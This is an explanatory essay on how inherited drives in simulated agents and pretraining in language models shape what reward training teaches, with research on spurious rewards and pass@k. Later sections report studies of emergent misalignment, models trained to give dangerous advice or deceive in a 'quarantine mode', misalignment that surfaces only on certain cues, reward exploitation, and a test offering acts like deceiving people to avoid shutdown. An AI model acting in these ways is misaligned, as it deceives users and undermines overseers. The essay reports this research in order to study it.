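Batali and Grundy explain the difference between worlds by how learning splits the problem. Evolution can find which states are good, while each agent learns what its acts do. This split helps when both parts are easy but finding the best act directly is hard, as in small-world. In count-flip, a simple rule gives a good act: turn a 0 into a 1 if there are few 1s, and a 1 into a 0 if there are many. Evolution can put that rule straight into the starting behaviour. An inherited drive is therefore most useful when good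 outcomes are easier to specify than good acts, which is also the usual argument for steering by drives. That argument clearly applied in one of the three worlds.

Accurate drives also evolved mainly in small-world. Among agents that chose directly from the state, the correlation between the reinforcement network's output and true fitness rose to just over 0.7 in small-world, reached about 0.4 in mod-inc, and levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip.

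To separate inherited drives from inherited behaviour, Batali and Grundy repeated some runs with action or prediction networks that were random at birth. The agents still inherited their drives but had to learn good behaviour. Their fitness fell, so inherited behaviour had been contributing a good deal. Yet the agents that predicted scores evolved more accurate drives than in the original runs. This fits with shielding, since selection should act more strongly against errors in a drive when agents can't rely on innate behaviour.

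The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. In the first generation, learning didn't help, because the drives were random. By generation 20, the drives were good enough for learning to improve behaviour. By generation 400, selection had made much of that learning unnecessary, and newborn agents that predicted scores did better than their ancestors in generation 20 had done after meeting every state 100 times.

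### Drives that work because they are inaccurate

The evolved drives often misjudged fitness in ways that helped the agent. In one small-world agent, the reinforcement network correctly gave high ratings to the four states with a fitness of 1, but also to three states with a fitness of 0, including state 14. This error helped in state 12, from which the agent could reach only states 13, 14 and 15. State 13 had a fitness of −1, and the other two had a fitness of 0. Because the agent treated any rating above 0.5 as a success, it learned to go to state 14 and avoid state 13. Singh and colleagues' bird similarly ate more when its reward differed from the designer's measure of success.

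Another agent's drive depended on a false picture of the world. This agent chose acts by predicting the next state, and it had inherited a strong tendency to make the first digit of every prediction a 1. It therefore confused state 0 with state 8, state 1 with state 9, and so on. In small-world, the states in each pair have the same fitness, so the error did no harm and left the agent with only eight states to distinguish.

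Its drive had evolved to suit these mistaken predictions. The reinforcement network rated state 0 at 0.004, although that state's fitness was 1, and rated state 14 at 0.009, although its fitness was 0. From state 13, the agent could reach either. It chose correctly because it mistook state 0 for state 8, which the network rated at 0.21. If an experimenter had corrected the agent's predictions without changing its drive, the agent would usually have gone to state 14.

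Batali and Grundy found distortions in every simulation. In the agents that predicted states, prediction errors grew slightly over the generations while fitness improved. Batali and Grundy attribute this to the early generations, when drives were so inaccurate that accurate predictions brought no advantage. A drive that works with one representation may fail with a better one, so a designer may not be able to treat drives and representations as separate parts. However, the simulated worlds were tiny, and an agent that had to cope with several worlds might gain more from accurate predictions.

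### Inheriting a readiness to learn

Starting weights can also affect learning without producing useful behaviour at birth. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment in which agents on a grid evolved to find food. During their lives, they learned only to predict what they would sense after each move. Nothing in this training marked food as good, yet after a few generations the agents got better at finding food as they learned. These populations also evolved faster and reached higher fitness than populations that didn't learn. Selection had probably favoured starting weights that prediction training happened to change in ways that helped the agents find food.

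Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, studied this kind of inheritance in deeper networks. In each generation, they trained every network on a task and then scored it. They made the next generation by taking the weights that the three best networks had before training and adding a little random noise. Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network could learn well.

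One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. Ordinary training and ordinary evolution each produced networks that balanced it for the full time. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. Their pushes to the left and right still matched those of successful networks more often than they would by chance. Midler and Pan Vazquez take this as a sign of hidden learning, but it is weak evidence because the networks still failed to balance the pole.

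The second task gave better evidence. A network had to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, networks got no better at this at birth, but they came to learn much faster. A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one from the last generation needed 148. Ordinary networks learned to distinguish plants from animals before birds from fish, but networks from late generations showed no such sequence.

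With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, evolution could use as many as 40 million passes to save about 1,450. The networks also evolved on the same facts they later had to learn, so the result doesn't establish that they would learn other things faster. Every repeat with the last generation took exactly 148 passes, which suggests that the repeats all started from the same evolved network.

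The result that Midler and Pan Vazquez present as support for the Baldwin effect supports only part of it. Learning became faster, but the learned knowledge did not become innate. This may be because performing badly before training did not lower a network's score. Batali and Grundy's agents did lose fitness while they learned, and their newborns improved. Nolfi and Floreano report a similar pattern in Mayley's simulations, where learned traits became more innate when learning reduced fitness more.

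This experiment can't be used to compare inherited drives with inherited behaviour, because the researchers supplied the training signal and the networks inherited only starting weights. It does complicate the idea of starting knowledge, because a designer who watched one of these networks before training would see no sign of the bias that cut its learning time by about 90%.

### How much a large learner needs to inherit

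Jacob Cannell thinks most of what the brain does is learned rather than inherited. In 2015 he described the brain as a universal learning machine, in which one powerful algorithm learns vision, language and social life from experience. If he is right, the knowledge built into an animal's inherited values and actions should matter less as the animal learns more. Byrnes largely agrees about the learning subsystem, but he expects the steering subsystem to contain many specific inherited mechanisms.

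They disagree mainly about how many drives people have. Cannell thinks a few general signals direct an infant's learning, such as better predictions, new information and empowerment (having many future options). He sees sex as the main exception. He thinks children come to want status because they discover that what their parents think affects what they themselves can do. They then try to influence their parents' minds much as they learned to control their own limbs.

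Byrnes objects that an infant can't calculate which acts will give it more options later in life. He thinks evolution instead provided many separate drives, such as a fear of heights, which together roughly serve to preserve those options. He also points out that such rough substitutes can fail in a new environment.

Byrnes and Cannell have argued over whether people innately like the look of certain landscapes. Cannell is sceptical, but Byrnes thinks they probably do, because an animal in the wrong place may drown, freeze or get eaten before it can learn to avoid it. He has in mind a crude response to some simple visual pattern, since a proper detector for trees or water would be too complicated to build in.

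Byrnes's argument depends on how many mistakes an agent can survive. In the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world, a healthy agent dies only after ten bites, so it has a chance to learn from the first. If one bite killed, no agent could learn to avoid carnivores by being bitten. Agents would need an innate tendency to keep away, or a drive that made the mere sight of a carnivore bad.

Batali and Grundy's results suggest treating values and actions separately. With 100 meetings per state, agents that predicted scores evolved hardly any accurate drives in the count-flip and mod-inc worlds and relied on innate behaviour. With 500 meetings, their drives became positively correlated with fitness in all three worlds. More learning apparently made inherited values more important, because the agents spent more of their lives influenced by them. Agents that chose actions directly from the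 state showed no such increase, so the pattern isn't general.

If Cannell is right, the designer of a large artificial learner could supply a few general drives and leave most of its values to experience. Much would then depend on the designer getting the training environment right. On Byrnes's view, an agent with so few drives might end up like the sociopaths he describes, so its designer would have to find and build in whatever innate drives make people care about one another. In both cases, the agent's starting behaviour would probably matter less after long training, unless it was strong enough to resist change.

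The simulations are too small to settle this. In the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world, each agent has 56 weights for choosing actions and 28 for evaluating situations, so its drives make up a third of its genes. In a large learner, the drives might be a few pages of code alongside billions of learned weights. None of the simulated agents could develop anything like a desire for status. A more informative experiment would evolve agents with larger action networks and much longer lives, then randomise either their inherited evaluations or their starting weights and measure which change did more damage.

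## Evidence from language models

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents had fewer than a hundred each. A developer first trains the network to predict text and only afterwards rewards it for particular answers. The designer of the tree-loving agent had reason to want this order, since a drive works better on a learner that can already tell a living tree from a plastic one. Researchers can use language models to test how much the effect of a reward depends on what the learner knows when it receives the reward.

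### Text first, reward afterwards

In pretraining, the network reads a huge amount of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts its weights to make each next token more probable. Pretraining doesn't treat any token as good or bad, but predicting a detective story or a chemistry textbook well requires some representation of motives or molecules. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage of the same training on selected text, such as worked maths problems. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

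Reward comes in the next stage, post-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a maths or programming question and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

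The reward carries very little information. A 500-token passage provides 500 corrections during pretraining, while a 500-token answer receives a single reward of 0 or 1. This reward can make the model favour some of the things it already writes, but it can't teach the model a proof it has never come close to writing.

The checking program resembles a drive because it doesn't learn, and it marks outcomes as good without specifying how to reach them. GRPO is also a policy-gradient method, so Turner's point applies to it. The reward adjusts the model's weights but isn't one of the model's inputs.

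Unlike a language model's reward, an animal's drives are present from birth, so hunger and pain can affect which concepts it forms. A base model forms its concepts without reward, from text by people who had drives, and it can describe greed, hunger and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. An animal's drives also keep working for life. The child in Byrnes's example stops wanting cake that has stopped being sweet, but developers usually switch the reward off before they release a model, so the reward can't correct the model afterwards. Food is also more rewarding to a hungry animal, whereas the checker gives 1 for a right answer whatever state the model is in.

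### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the pretrained model fixed and varied the reward. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with about 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it with different rewards and measured the change on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains in the first version of their paper:

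| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, because the reward was random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they often failed with other model families, such as Meta's Llama3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition.

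Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO on how much a token's probability can change in one round. Without clipping, if a coin toss decided whether each answer became more or less likely, the changes would average out to zero. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token with a probability of 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, because that would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, this included reasoning by writing out computer code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, and Shao and colleagues think the habit helped.

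Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, neither model could complete any problems. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

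Part of the gain may reflect an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base model did much worse when they wrapped each question in a chat format that wasn't used in its pretraining. Much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to the score it could get without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardised ones. They argue that reward training should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any training.

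Leaked problems and bad formatting probably account for much of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but they can't account for everything. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without leaked problems, because an accurate model writes few wrong answers for a random reward to strengthen by accident. They also think clipping is too weak to explain the gains.

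### The same answers and rewards, given to two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by holding the rewards fixed and changing the model. The study used two checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same OLMo-2 model. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the answers received random rewards. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

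| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from either set of answers. Chen et al.'s explanation can't account for this difference by itself, because both checkpoints received reward for the same mistakes. Leaked test problems can't explain all of it either, since the problems were synthetic. Something in the model's weights made the same training help one checkpoint more than the other.

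The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it was. One run ended at 80%, but the mean gain was 4.5 points, which implies that most runs gained little or got worse. Picking out the good run also requires the correct answers, so random rewards aren't a practical way to train a model. They are more useful as a test of what a model is ready to learn.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a later midtraining checkpoint on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, but had random tokens in place of the problem. With random rewards, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so it must have prompted behaviour the model had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such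 as a more reliable way of choosing each next token.

These results refute the general claim that random rewards stop working once researchers remove leaked problems. They support Shao and colleagues' broader finding that a reward's effect varies between pretrained models. The cause is still disputed, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### Whether reward adds abilities

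Correct rewards clearly raise test scores. They may do so by teaching the model something new, or by making it more likely to write answers it could already write occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by allowing each model many attempts. A model that gets a problem right with probability *p* on each attempt solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

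pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reward training can make a model far more useful while shrinking the set of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one on 5% of attempts and the other on 2%, for an average single-attempt score of 3.5%. After reward training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second, for an average of 45%. If each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs only one to succeed, the base model averages 99.7% and the trained model 50%.

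Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With a 32-billion-weight model on the Minerva test, the base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one answer. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, let a model solve new problems.

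They contrast this with games such as Go, where reinforcement learning has found new strategies. One reason for the difference may be how often the program is rewarded. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, so even weak play produces a useful signal. A language model that fails a maths problem on every attempt gets a reward of 0 each time, which gives it no such signal.

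Later studies dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue in ProRL (2025) that prolonged reward training can solve some problems that the base model fails to solve however often it is sampled. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward training to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that scores rose both with one attempt and with 32. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air on multi-step tasks, which Yue and colleagues had named as a promising direction. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen.

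Sixteen or 32 attempts are too few to show that a problem is beyond the base model's reach. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but a 92% chance in 256. Some of the problems that looked new in *KARL* could therefore have been within the base model's reach. ProRL's claim bears more directly on this question because it concerns problems that the base model did not solve even with extensive sampling.

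*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that neither side can be right about all models, because the answer depends on what the base model can do. Qu distinguishes the ability to carry out each step of a solution from the ability to produce the whole solution. A model might perform each of ten steps perfectly when told which one to do, yet pick the right next step only one time in ten. It would then complete the solution once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. In Qu's experiments, checkpoints that had mastered every step sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a full solution during training. After a modest amount of teaching on how to combine the steps, the models could produce full solutions, and training with rewards then improved them substantially.

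Reward training can therefore build skills from parts the model already has, but only if the model occasionally succeeds. The same was true of the formula for a prior policy, in which no finite reward could make an act possible if its prior probability was 0. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that the base model's score over several attempts predicted its score after reward training well. Yue and colleagues' result still describes what happened to the models they tested, but the newer work counts against treating it as a general limit on reward training.

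### One act under two descriptions

Post-training also affects a model's character. Researchers have found that teaching a model a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. How much the model changes depends partly on how the training prompt describes the habit.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on example answers, without using reward. In a simple case, every example answered a maths question in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the researchers instead began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out when testing, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, but the instruction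 gave the model a reason to answer in Spanish.

They used the same method on examples of insecure code. Adding a line to the training prompts that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its bad behaviour in other conversations, although it still learned to write insecure code. A similar line that didn't mention any flaw had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues think the description works by making the examples less surprising. Training has little effect on behaviour that is already probable, as with the agents that were born approaching plants. If the description raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push towards that word in training, which is roughly 1 minus its probability, falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

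This explanation implies that the model has to understand the description. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a smaller model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations changed what the model learned from later training only after it had been taught the associations.

Despite this protection, some prompts, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code, brought out the wider bad behaviour. Related work on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. In 2026, *Conditional misalignment* argued that common remedies of this kind can leave bad behaviour in place but make it appear only when the prompt contains certain cues.

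### Giving a word its meaning before the reward

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, extended the idea to reward. They worked mainly with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion weights. They midtrained it on about 300 million tokens of invented documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token with no earlier meaning. The documents described AI systems that gave dangerous advice or deceived people in this mode but behaved well otherwise.

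The researchers then had the model answer about 15,400 questions on money, medicine and extreme sports, and another language model gave higher rewards to more dangerous advice. The training prompts placed the model in quarantine mode, but the main tests didn't.

Without documents or prompts about a quarantine mode, reward training made the model give harmful advice almost all the time and behave badly on unrelated tests too. A model trained on documents that described several kinds of bad behaviour in this mode stayed close to harmless outside it in every run. Other models were trained on documents in which an AI in quarantine mode steers every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. They had the same reward and the same mode in their training prompts, but their harmful behaviour often spread outside the mode. What a model had learned about the mode therefore affected what it learned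 from the reward.

When O'Brien and colleagues trained with example answers instead of reward, the method cut harmful advice outside the mode from 49% to 21%, and bad behaviour on other tests from 41% to 17%. But telling the model it was in "quarantine mode" brought harmful advice back up to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%, although neither prompt contained the special token. The method didn't work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Describing the bad behaviour in the training prompt generally worked as well or better, though this failed in at least one run when only harmful advice was rewarded. The experiment is good evidence that earlier text can change the effect of a reward, but much weaker evidence that developers can rely on the method for safety.

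### What a model has read about AI

A base model's training data also includes a great deal of text about how AI systems behave, from science fiction to research on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects the model's own choices. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a serious choice and behaved either well or badly.

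The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable act and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned act.

| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
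| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because the researchers had produced thousands of documents for each question in the other column. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered, where bad examples had no effect.

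Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned act 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so further training can reverse the effect of a starting representation. One possible reason is that this model had a clearer representation of the bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away.

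The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and the test was a choice between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Good examples in pretraining also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The post-training didn't include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the study didn't test whether the effect would persist through a long stage of it. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment partly fills that gap, though the two teams share several members.

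### How far a reward depends on the model it meets

Mao and colleagues also varied the reward and the model together, which allows a direct answer for one kind of task. They gave correct or random rewards to OLMo-2 checkpoints from different stages of training. These are the mean gains on synthetic arithmetic for two pretraining checkpoints, in percentage points:

| Text read before the reward | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
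|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 |

Correct rewards produced no more improvement than random ones at the early checkpoint, but about 75 points more at the later one. More pretraining added 79 points to the gain from correct rewards but only about 4 to the gain from random ones. The improvement therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for the reward and pretraining. Random rewards became much more effective early in midtraining, with a mean gain of 26.8 points, but their mean gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve midtraining checkpoints.

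A model's initial test score is a poor guide to how it will respond to reinforcement learning. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Unwanted behaviour also depends on the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can exploit a flaw in its reward only if it can produce the behaviour that triggers the flaw. It cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted doing so even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

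In these experiments, the result of reward training depends almost entirely on the starting model when that model never produces an answer that earns reward, because the reward then has nothing to strengthen. Once the model succeeds occasionally, the choice of reward matters a great deal, though the model's prior concepts can still affect how widely it applies the resulting habit. Mao and colleagues' runs lasted only 500 steps, so they can't show whether much longer reward training would overcome a poor start.
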